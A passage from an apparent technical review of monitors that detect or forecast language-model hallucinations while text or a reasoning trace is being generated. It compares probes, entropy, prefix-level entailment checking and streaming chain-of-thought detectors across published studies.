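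A linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token predicted how often each prompt would lead to a hallucination, with a correlation of 0.776 between predicted and observed rates. Most of this correlation came from differences between categories of prompt, such as arithmetic and invented entities. The correlation was −0.05 within the prompts about invented entities and −0.20 within the false-premise prompts. The 14 factual prompts were the only category with a positive correlation, 0.45, which could be due to chance.

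Akarlar's best-supported finding is that the same prompt often produces both true and false completions. Larger samples and a test on more than one small model would be needed to establish how soon the outcome becomes fixed, and whether switching from a false answer to a true one is harder than the reverse.

### One error leading to others

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, United States senators and flight connections, with 500 questions on each topic. GPT-4 committed to an answer at the start, beginning with "Yes" or "No", 95.7 per cent of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.4 per cent of the time, although the problems are hard to solve in a single step.

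After a wrong first word, the models gave false reasons for it. GPT-4 stated that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it correctly answered no. Across the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern *snowballing*, in which an early error leads to further errors consistent with it, including errors the model would avoid in isolation.

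The error begins with the wrong "No." A monitor that raises an alarm at that word is too late to prevent the wrong answer but early enough to prevent the invented factors. Its lead time therefore depends on which false statement it is meant to predict.

Error rates fell when Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, to zero on the senator questions, at most 10 per cent on primes and at most 30 per cent on flights. Many of the original failures came from choosing an answer before working it out. A mistake in the written steps could still lead to further mistakes, so reasoning first changed when the models committed to an answer but did not stop them from committing to a wrong one.

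### Early errors in reasoning traces

Current reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of intermediate steps, called a *trace*, before the final answer, so a mistake can occur long before the response ends. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied traces that a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote for competition mathematics problems. They split the traces at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid, with human checks. More than 85 per cent of the transitions from a valid to an invalid segment fell in the first 30 per cent of the trace.

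Giving an error's position as a percentage of the trace makes it look earlier than a token count would, because failing traces continue for much longer after the mistake. An error at token 1,000 is halfway through a 2,000-token trace but a tenth of the way through a 10,000-token one. Zhu and colleagues also found that entropy spikes at the invalid segment. Because the spike coincides with the error, it is clearer evidence that entropy can help detect errors than that it can give early warning of them.

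They then returned to the last valid segment before each error and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20 per cent of failing traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In those traces, V was therefore below 1 just before the error, and the later failure depended on what the model sampled next. This doesn't show that a model can recover once the error is in the text, because resampling removed the error.

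The remaining traces, up to four fifths, are harder to interpret. If V was already near 1 before the first invalid segment, a monitor could in principle have warned of the failure. But V may have been near 1 from the start because the problem was too hard. A small sample can also miss a possible recovery, since four continuations all fail 41 per cent of the time when V = 0.8.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, left the errors in place. They selected 131 mathematics problems that each of five models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For each model and problem, they cut one wrong trace at 10 per cent intervals, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. They did the same with correct traces. The table gives the accuracy of the continuations for three of the models.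 All three started from the small model that Zhu and colleagues used.

| Model | From the question | After 30% of a wrong trace | After 30% of a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained to continue from wrong prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Given the first 30 per cent of a trace, the original model's accuracy was 32 points lower when the trace was wrong than when it was correct. The gap would be about zero, with all the figures near 50, if this prefix never affected the outcome, and 100 points if it always settled it. The prefix therefore helps predict how an individual run will end but leaves most of the outcome undecided. Accuracy continued to fall as the wrong prefix grew longer.

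Many of these wrong prefixes probably contain an error, given how early Zhu and colleagues found the first mistakes. If so, the model recovered from an error in some continuations. Training also affects recovery. The model trained on wrong prefixes lost 6.5 points after a wrong start, compared with 12.0 for the original, but it gained less from a correct start. How fast V rises after a mistake therefore depends on the model.

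### The weight of the first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, compared the answer a model gives after its first reasoning step with the answer it gives at the end of the full trace. They defined the first step as everything before the model first writes "Alternatively", and made the model answer immediately after it. For a model with seven billion parameters, final accuracy was on average 40 percentage points lower when the first answer was wrong, and the correlation between the correctness of the two answers was 0.60.

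Models tend to get both the first step and the final answer wrong on hard problems, which raises the correlation between the two. But the drop was still 33 points on the easiest third of the difficulty scale and 43 points on the hardest, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. A first step defined by "Alternatively" can also be long and may already contain most of a solution.

Liao and colleagues tested the causal effect of the first step by giving the model a correct solution as that step, with the sentences that stated the answer removed. In a second version, they changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10. Final accuracy was 94.8 per cent with the correct version and 28.5 per cent with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4 and 37.0 per cent. But the inserted text was almost a complete solution, so it probably influenced the result more than an ordinary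 opening would. When they tested eight models on a benchmark of flawed first steps, accuracy fell by at most 11.4 per cent.

### Answers that change late

A wrong answer may still change late in a reasoning trace. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut finished traces at 75 per cent of their length and had the model rewrite the rest. They tested five models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. In all 20 combinations, the model repeated its original answer more often when that answer was correct than when it was wrong.

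On a 2026 mathematics competition, 87.8 per cent of the correct answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reappeared, compared with 48.1 per cent of its wrong ones. On a set of science problems, the figures were 66.0 and 22.3 per cent. The model may replace one wrong answer with another, so V can stay high while the answer remains unstable.

This instability helps identify failures. Iwase and colleagues scored each trace by whether its answer reappeared and computed AUROC only among traces for the same problem. Average AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, and the method beat every alternative they tested in 15 of the 20 combinations. The method needs the finished trace to find the 75 per cent mark and to know the original answer, so it can't warn of an error during the first attempt.

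The result also conflicts with Akarlar's account, in which correct runs are fragile and incorrect ones are stable. This may be because Akarlar's patching prompts had a few wrong continuations that the model strongly favoured, whereas a hard mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. If so, stability would depend on how much probability the model gives an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

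These experiments suggest that how early a monitor can warn of an error depends on the kind of failure. When one draw selects a false name or date, V may not move until the error begins, so a monitor can at best detect the error without delay. In a long trace, V can rise well before the wrong final answer, but the model may still recover after the alarm. In Kim and colleagues' data, when the original model continues from the first 30 per cent of a wrong trace, it reaches the correct answer 38 per cent of the time, and stopping it at that point would prevent those recoveries.

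## Monitors that read factual text as it is written

When a language model picks a name or date in a single random draw, a monitor has little evidence beforehand that it will be wrong. Most monitors for factual answers score the false words themselves, after the model has written them.

### What a monitor can read at each token

The signals that need the least computation come from the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over all possible next tokens. *Surprisal* is −log₂ *p* for the token the software drew, so an unlikely token has a high surprisal. Perplexity, another common measure, ranks single tokens in the same order as surprisal.

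Suppose the model is about to write the day of Noether's birthday and gives "23" a probability of 60 per cent and four other days, including "14", 10 per cent each.

| Signal at the day | Sound run ("23") | Failing run ("14") |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.77 bits | 1.77 bits |
| Surprisal | 0.74 bits | 3.32 bits |

The software can compute the entropy before it draws the day, but the value is the same in both runs. Surprisal differs between the runs, but the software can compute it only after the draw. Surprisal is also misleading if the model has learned the wrong date. If "14" had a probability of 60 per cent and "23" had 10 per cent, the correct run, with "23", would have the higher surprisal.

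A hidden state can contain information that the probabilities don't, such as traces of what the model has learned about Noether. The model computes the hidden state of "14" when it processes that token to predict the next one. A probe can therefore score "14" only after "14" is written, but before "April" appears.

If the answer is supposed to follow a supplied document, a monitor can also compare the text so far with that document. This requires a second model but no access to the first model's internals.

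### The first false token

Snel and Oh tested the probability-based signals on RAGTruth. They recomputed the next-token probabilities for responses from four open models, which contained between 1,395 and 1,953 false passages per model, and compared the tokens at each position within a false passage with the sound tokens. AUROC dropped after the first false token, most clearly for entropy, where it fell from near 0.8 to just above 0.5. Once the model has written a false day such as "14", it can predict "April" as confidently as it would after the true day.

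The result for the first token varied widely between responses, so a threshold that works on one answer may fail on the next. The comparison may also overstate how well entropy detects errors. The correct tokens include many easy words such as "of", while the first token of a name or date is hard to predict whether or not the name or date is true. Obeso and colleagues compared invented names and dates only with genuine ones, and entropy's AUROC on long answers was 0.71 to 0.74. Their data and scoring differ from Snel and Oh's, so the gap between the results is only a hint of how much the easy words matter.

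Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers on hidden states to label each token as sound, as the start of a false passage or as its continuation. For SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a small network that read one token at a time also detected starts better than continuations, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.72 in a single training run.

Even at 0.90, most alarms were false because starts are rare, making up 265 of the 10,985 test tokens. The network found 39 per cent of the starts with a precision of 32 per cent, or about 103 correct alarms and 220 false ones. A more elaborate classifier raised precision to 54 per cent but found only 23 per cent of the starts. It also needs the finished response, because it reads the text in both directions.

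Many studies don't score the start of an error separately. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) computes precision and recall over all false tokens together. A detector that flags the last six tokens of a ten-token error therefore scores the same as one that flags the first six, although it raises the alarm four tokens later.

Such scores depend mostly on the later tokens of false passages. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) found that a word in RAGTruth is false with probability 0.006 if the previous word is correct and 0.902 if the previous word is false. False passages therefore have an average length of 1/(1 − 0.902), or about ten words, and roughly nine in ten false words come after the first word of a false passage.

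Itkin combined three signals: the text's overlap with the source document, a model's judgment of whether the document supports each sentence, and surprisal computed by a small outside model. Classifying each word separately gave an AUROC of 0.730. A network that also used the neighboring words reached 0.840, because clear evidence at one word helps classify ambiguous words beside it. But this network also reads in both directions, so it can't run during generation. Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* studies how long a live monitor takes to react.

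### Probes for invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues built their probes to monitor long answers as they are written. They asked models about scientific topics, famous people, court cases and published references, and requested as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the names, dates and citations in each answer and checked them using web search. Anything it could not confirm counted as invented. A human annotator who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84 per cent of them.

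They trained the probes on about 25,000 answers. Since a marked passage often starts before the actual mistake, they combined two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ over tokens CE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σ over passages CE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy used to train pre-generation probes. *p*ᵢ is the probe's score for token *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the token lies in an invented passage, and *y*ₛ is 1 if the passage is invented. Tokens inside marked passages have ten times the weight of other tokens in the first sum.

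Suppose a model writes "23 March 1885" and the probe scores the three tokens 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the token loss is 4.71, and nearly all of it comes from the day and month, which are correct. The passage loss is 0.11 because it depends only on the highest score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from a label for every token and later concentrates on the most revealing one.

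This training discourages the probe from warning of an error before it is written. The token loss labels every token outside a marked passage as 0, including the words just before an invented date, such as "born on", so it penalizes the probe for giving those words a high score.

Obeso and colleagues also trained probes together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model's layers. Adapters make the hidden states more informative, but they can change what the model writes. When training penalized changes to the next-token probabilities, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model kept nearly the same output and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

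For the evaluation, Obeso and colleagues used the highest token score within each name, date or citation, so the results measure recognition at or after the start of the marked passage. The table gives AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, then the share of invented items the detector finds when it wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine ones.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia questions |
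|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 (30%) | 0.65 (24%) | 0.84 (55%) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 (39%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| Linear probe | 0.87 (65%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.95 (86%) |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 (72%) | 0.91 (71%) | 0.98 (95%) |

The probes were not trained on the medical prompts, so they work on topics beyond those in their training data. Their advantage is less certain on short answers. For the smaller Llama model, entropy scored 0.94 on trivia and the linear probe scored 0.92.

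Any system that acts on every flag still has difficulty with long answers. In a biography with forty genuine names and dates, the best probe would wrongly flag about four and miss more than a quarter of the invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping short answers at the first high score and replacing them with "I don't know". Reducing errors by a useful amount this way also replaced about half of the correct answers.

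A probe built on one model can also read text written by another. When Obeso and colleagues tried this, AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, and probes on larger models did better. Gupta and Buscaldi found that a smaller outside model could match or beat the writing model's own hidden states at finding where errors start. An outside model has no access to the writing model's uncertainty during sampling. Much of the signal must therefore come from the written claim and from what the outside model has learned about the claim's subject, so it is again a signal for recognizing errors.

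### Checking an unfinished sentence against its source

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. NLI models normally judge complete sentences. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) extends the task to unfinished ones, called prefixes. A prefix counts as supported if some sensible completion of it would agree with the source document.

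If the source gives Noether's birthday as 23 March 1882, the prefix "Emmy Noether was born on" is supported because a true completion exists, even if the language model is about to write "14". By definition, then, a perfect PrefixNLI model gives no advance warning, since it detects an error only once the error is in the text.

Harary and colleagues labeled a prefix as supported if it ended before the first false passage, and as unsupported if it contained that whole passage. They left out prefixes that ended partway through the passage, because the existing annotations weren't enough to label them. If the false passage were "14 April 1885", the test would include the prefix ending in "1885" but not the one ending in "14". The scores therefore measure how well false passages are recognized once they are complete, not at their first token.

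A one-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored an F1 of 78.1 on news summaries that language models had edited, compared with 72.9 for the best existing checker of similar size. F1 combines precision and recall into one number up to 100. On RAGTruth summaries, the scores were 47.6 and 33.3. The edited summaries supplied equal numbers of supported and unsupported prefixes at each length, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When less than about a third of the sentence had been written, the new model's F1 was only 27.0.

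A checker like this can prevent an error without predicting it. Before the writing model chooses a token, Harary and colleagues add each likely candidate to the prefix in turn and have the checker estimate the probability *p* that the result is supported. If *p* is below 0.5, the software adds a penalty of λ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the candidate's score, where λ sets the penalty's strength. With *p* = 0.1 and λ = 1, the candidate becomes nine times less likely relative to candidates without a penalty, so the model can write a true name where it would otherwise have written a false one.

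With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the share of supported sentences from 81.5 to 87.0 per cent on one set of news articles and from 87.9 to 90.8 per cent on another. The time per summary on the first set rose from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds. Another NLI model judged whether sentences were supported, and it may miss some of the same errors as the checker. Ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved clearly on the first set, but hardly at all on the second.

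Harary and colleagues compared their method with *lookahead*, which completes the summary after each candidate and checks the finished text. They object that lookahead penalizes a sound prefix for an error that appears only in the completion. That penalty would be useful to an early-warning monitor, because checking one completion gives a crude estimate of the probability that the prefix will lead to an error. With a one-billion-parameter model writing the summaries for the first set of articles, lookahead raised the share of supported sentences from 66.7 to 70.9 per cent, while the prefix checker raised it to 74.8. Lookahead took 114 seconds per summary, and the prefix checker took 5.

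### Claims of advance warning

The claim that tokens before a hallucination can predict it goes back to Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar's *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2024, first posted in 2023). They asked six open models trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. For each answer, they recorded several signals at the first generation position, after the model had processed the question but before it had written anything. The software always picked the most likely token, so each model gave only one answer to each question.

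A small network trained on the activations of the model's last layer predicted wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80 on the separate question sets. The next-token probabilities gave 0.59 to 0.72. Measures of which question words had most influenced the first token mostly performed close to chance.

By the definitions used for other monitors, this is a pre-generation forecast. The first token was a line break in 96 per cent of responses, so even a probe that read it would have gained almost no information about the answer from the token itself. Snyder and colleagues also combined the signals from all the generated tokens and saw no meaningful improvement. For Falcon-40B on trivia questions, the small difference in entropy between right and wrong answers stayed about the same over the first ten tokens.

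A monitor can predict errors partly from the type of question. Falcon-40B answered 67 per cent of trivia questions correctly but 6 per cent of birthplace questions. A classifier that used the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 on the separate question sets and 0.82 when Snyder and colleagues combined them, as one would expect if recognizing birthplace questions improved its score.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, measured how much better a probe performs after the answer is written than before. Three models answered questions about supplied passages in English, Hindi and Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Singh trained one linear probe on the last token of each prompt and another on the last token of each answer. The table gives their AUROC.

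| Model | English, before the answer | English, after it | Hinglish, before the answer | Hinglish, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.755 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.837 | 0.962 | 0.981 |

Reading the answer helped in every case, but in English, 65 to 86 per cent of the final probe's advantage over chance was already present before the first token. Each question again had only one answer, so the probe could do well by separating hard questions from easy ones.

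The high Hinglish figures are less reliable. Under 1 per cent of Mistral's 2,242 Hinglish answers, at most 22, counted as correct. Singh's labels also depend on word overlap with the reference answer, so a probe at the end of the answer may partly be detecting length.

Singh also replaced the linear probes with small neural networks. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) had proposed such networks for real-time detection because a linear probe can miss complex patterns. In Singh's tests, the networks rarely improved much on the linear probes. With so few correct Hinglish answers from Mistral to learn from, the network at the prompt's last token reached only 0.699, compared with 0.893 for the linear probe.

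Some monitors called "early warning" systems raise the alarm at the error. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) presents one whose score crosses its threshold within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the start of a factual error. In its example, "The capital of France is Zurich", the score spikes near "Zurich". Stopping there can save about 18 tokens per failing response, but the alarm leaves almost no time to act before the model writes the false name. Measured token by token, 71.8 per cent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it found 68.4 per cent of the false tokens.

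### What hidden states add to the visible signals

A probe's AUROC doesn't show whether hidden states are worth using, since signals that are easier to obtain might identify the same errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong detector without hidden states, using the question, the text and form of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They then added the score of a hidden-state probe as another input.

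The experiments covered two models on two cybersecurity tasks, open recall and multiple choice. In open recall, the model had to supply the catalogue number of a known attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The probe read the hidden states of the catalogue numbers or the answer letter, so it scored the possible error itself. The table gives AUROC, and the multiple-choice baseline includes the full response.

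| Model and task | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |

On open recall, hidden states appear to predict errors well on their own but add almost nothing to the visible signals. This task unusually favors the visible signals because the same catalogue numbers could occur in training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones exist. For Qwen, the numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Changing how the probe represented each number raised Qwen's gain from hidden states to 0.004 at most.

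The gains on open recall are small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. Across both models and both tasks, the gains in the table closed 14 to 17 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1. Hidden states thus added some information in every case, but much less than their separate scores suggest.

In a live monitor, the baseline takes more computation than the probe because it needs the completed response and several further answers to the same question, while the probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and repeated answers from the baseline, adding hidden states helped more, but the combined detector was less accurate than before.

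## Monitors that read a chain of thought as it is written

In a reasoning trace, a model can write a false step, correct it several steps later and still finish with the right answer, whereas a false birthday in a one-sentence answer stays uncorrected. An error in the text so far and a wrong final answer are therefore different targets, and a monitor that predicts one may be poor at predicting the other.

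Suppose someone asks how old Noether was when she died, and the model writes six steps. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Step | Text | Is this step false? | Does an error still affect the reasoning? | At or after the first error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noether was born in March 1882. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | She died in April 1935. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1935 − 1882 = 43. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
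| 4 | April comes after March, so she had already had her birthday that year. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Check: 1882 + 53 = 1935, so the difference is 53. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | She was 53. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An alarm at step 3 is correct if the monitor is supposed to detect false steps, but it is a false alarm if the monitor is supposed to predict a wrong final answer. Researchers have trained monitors on each of the three sets of labels in the table and on the correctness of the final answer, so the monitors' scores aren't directly comparable.

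### Forecasting the final answer

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a chain of thought would end in a correct answer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on multiple-choice algebra (AQuA), competition problems (Olympiad) and Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12). For each model and problem set, they selected 10,000 responses for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them correct.

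The probe, a small neural network, read the hidden state of the last token of the prompt and then of the last token in each tenth of the trace. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts. For comparison, the first column of figures is for BERT, an older language model that Afzal and colleagues trained to make the same forecast from the words of the prompt.

| Model and problems | BERT, prompt only | Probe, prompt only | 10% of trace | 50% | 90% | Full trace |
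|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5 | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 69.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Llama, Cn-k12 | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1 | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, Olympiad | 68.8 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, Cn-k12 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 |

For Llama on Olympiad and Cn-k12, reading the trace did not significantly improve on the forecast from the prompt. It helped in the other four cases, but often late. The probe's score for Mistral on AQuA rose by 12.8 points in the last tenth of the trace. Mistral's wrong answers there often include a claim that the question or the answer options are mistaken, and in the printed examples this claim comes at the end. The probe may have used that claim, which would not help an early forecast.

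Afzal and colleagues suggest that the early hidden states may already contain the final answer. To test this, they stopped Llama partway through and told it to answer immediately. After 30 per cent of an Olympiad trace, only 21 of 100 answers matched the answer it gave when allowed to finish, although the probe's forecasts at that point were right 73.8 per cent of the time. A probe can evidently predict success before the model is able to state the answer, probably by detecting whether the model can solve this kind of problem. The instruction to stop also disrupted the model, since only 57 of 100 answers matched even after 99 per cent of the trace.

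A live monitor can't be set to act when a trace is 30 per cent complete, because the final length isn't known yet. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, measured position in tokens instead. David took 750 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and 750 from the two hardest. The main model, Qwen3-8B, solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. David averaged the hidden states of the four most recent tokens at ten points between token 4 and token 512, and trained a linear probe at each point.

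After four reasoning tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and was right 76 per cent of the time. Its AUROC stayed near 0.8 past token 100. A combination of entropy and length reached only 0.59 at token 8. Among the easy problems, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.77 at token 4 to 0.84 at token 32, and among the hard ones it rose from 0.72 to 0.76 between the same tokens.

The equal numbers of easy and hard problems ensure a wide range of difficulty, but the probe can still use difficulty to predict errors. With these success rates, a forecast based only on whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of 0.77.

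All 1,500 traces had at least four tokens, but only 566 reached token 512, and those were mostly for hard problems. David attributes the decline in the probe's overall performance at longer prefixes to this change in the mix of problems.

Token 512 was also the length limit, so those 566 traces were cut off there. Qwen3-8B gave about 620 wrong answers, and many may have been wrong only because the model ran out of tokens. The probe may therefore have been partly predicting length. Length is unlikely to explain all of the probe's performance, because the early AUROC remained above 0.84 when David tested only long traces.

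Both studies always used the model's most likely next token, so the question determined the first four tokens and they added no new information. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that hidden states contain signs of an error before it appears in the text. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first reasoning step predicted a wrong final answer with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used the words of that step.

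That gap is weak evidence for the claim. The probe's figure comes from 89 traces, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.84. The hidden state also depends on the question, which the word classifier had no access to, so the probe may have detected only that some problems were hard.

The value of waiting for more of the trace seems to vary between models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the average probe scores of correct and wrong traces was largest at the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 as the trace continued.

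### A score that can rise and fall

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a monitor that treats each sentence as one step and updates its score after every step. They collected about 8,200 usable traces, containing about 202,000 sentences, from three models answering questions that combine several facts or require several steps of reasoning.

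Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each step two labels. The *step label* marks whether the step introduces something false or unsupported, and the *prefix label* marks whether the reasoning so far is still affected by an error. These labels correspond to the first two columns of labels in the Noether table, where the prefix label returns to 0 at step 5. The last prefix label must match the outcome, so it is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lu and colleagues discarded traces that broke this rule. People who checked 5 per cent of the remaining data agreed with over 96 per cent of the labels.

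To score a step, the monitor first combines the hidden states of its tokens into one vector:

*z* = Σ αⱼ *h*ⱼ, with αⱼ proportional to exp((*j* − 1)/(*L* − 1))

The method takes a weighted average of the hidden states of the tokens in a step. The last token has 2.7 times the weight of the first because its hidden state can reflect the whole sentence. The average is rescaled to length 1, and a probe uses it to compute the *step score*, the estimated probability that the step is false. Earlier sentences are excluded because each new sentence would count for less and less in an average over the whole trace. Compared with such an average, this method raised the step score's AUROC from 0.823 to 0.878 for Llama-3.1-8B.

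A second probe takes the same vector and the step score and produces the *prefix score*, the estimated probability that the reasoning is still affected by an error. This probe does not receive its previous score, so any information about earlier mistakes has to come from the hidden states, which depend on everything written so far.

Two losses train the prefix score. The first compares it with the prefix label at every step and gives the last step extra weight. The second makes it respond to new errors:

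penalty = max(0, step score − prefix score)² × (step score)²

If the step score jumps to 0.9 while the prefix score is still 0.3, the penalty is 0.6² × 0.9², or 0.29. If the step score is 0.3 and the prefix score is 0.9, there is no penalty. This loss therefore pulls the prefix score up after a suspicious step but not down after a sound one. The prefix score can still fall, because the prefix labels fall when the model corrects itself.

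In the example traces, the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correct steps. Lu and colleagues interpret this pattern as a property of hallucination in long reasoning, but it may come partly from the one-sided penalty. Training a version without that penalty would help separate the two explanations.

The *Local* results compare the prefix score with the prefix label at every step, while the *Final* results use only the score at the last step to classify the answer as right or wrong.

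| Model | Step score, AUROC | Prefix score, Local AUROC | Prefix score, Final AUROC | Final accuracy | Share of final answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.878 | 0.873 | 0.727 | 78.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.811 | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.933 | 0.880 | 0.922 | 87.5% | 48.3% |

For Llama, the Final accuracy of 78 per cent may be only slightly better than that of calling every answer wrong, which would be right 73.5 per cent of the time if the test answers were wrong as often as those in the whole dataset.

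A probe can do well on the Local test and poorly on the Final one. For Llama, a probe that averaged the hidden states of the whole prefix had a Local AUROC of 0.867 but a Final AUROC of 0.611. Errors accumulate as a trace goes on, so a score that increased with length would probably do well on the Local test, but that advantage disappears at the last step.

Neither result measures advance warning. By the last step, the model has usually written its answer. At earlier steps, the prefix label stays at 0 until an error appears, so training discourages early warnings, as it did for Obeso and colleagues' probes. Before Claude labeled the steps, Lu and colleagues told it whether the final answer was correct and, if not, required it to find the step where the reasoning went wrong. This makes the labels consistent with the outcome, but it may lead Claude to mark a doubtful step as false in a failed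 trace and accept a similar step in a successful one.

Early errors were also the hardest to catch at a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the step score caught only about a third of the false steps in the first third of Llama's traces, but over 80 per cent in the last third. Precision was about 0.75 throughout. AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third to 0.82 in the last, so the step score was better at ranking false steps above correct ones early in a trace, even though most early errors scored below the threshold. A lower threshold at the start of a trace might catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

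### Eight measures of a changing score

Because AUROC doesn't measure timing, Lu and colleagues added eight metrics for how the prefix score behaves when an error appears, when the model recovers and when the monitor raises a false alarm. Suppose the prefix scores for the six Noether steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and a score above 0.5 raises an alarm. The first error is at step 3 and the recovery is at step 5.

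| Metric | What it measures | Noether trace |
|---|---|---|
| Snap magnitude | Rise in the score at the first error | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 |
| Detection lag | Steps from the first error to the alarm | 1 |
| Immediate capture rate | Share of traces with an error whose lag is zero | Not captured |
| Brake strength | Fall in the score at the recovery | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 |
| Lingering time | Steps for which the alarm continues after the recovery | 1 |
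| Healed within three | Whether the score drops below 0.5 within three steps, starting at the recovery | Yes |
| Recovery score | 1 minus the average score on sound prefixes after the first error | 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 |
| False-positive length | Average length of an unbroken stretch of false alarms | 1 |

The recovery metrics matter because an alarm that stays on after a correction could stop a trace that is heading for the right answer. The new monitor did consistently well across all eight metrics for Llama and Qwen. The probe that averages the whole prefix did clearly worse, although its Local AUROC was almost as high as the new monitor's.

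A monitor that raises an alarm at every step has a lag of zero and a perfect immediate capture rate, and its false alarms show up only in the other metrics. If a monitor never detects an error, its lag is set to the number of steps from the error through the end of the trace, including the step with the error. An error in the last step that the monitor misses completely therefore has a lag of 1, the same as an error it detects one step late. An alarm before the first error earns no credit on any metric and counts as a false positive, even if the trace goes on to fail.

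### Locating the first false step

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, use the third set of labels in the Noether table, where every step after the first error counts as incorrect, even the successful correction at step 5. They aim to find the step where the reasoning first goes wrong and don't try to judge whether it recovers.

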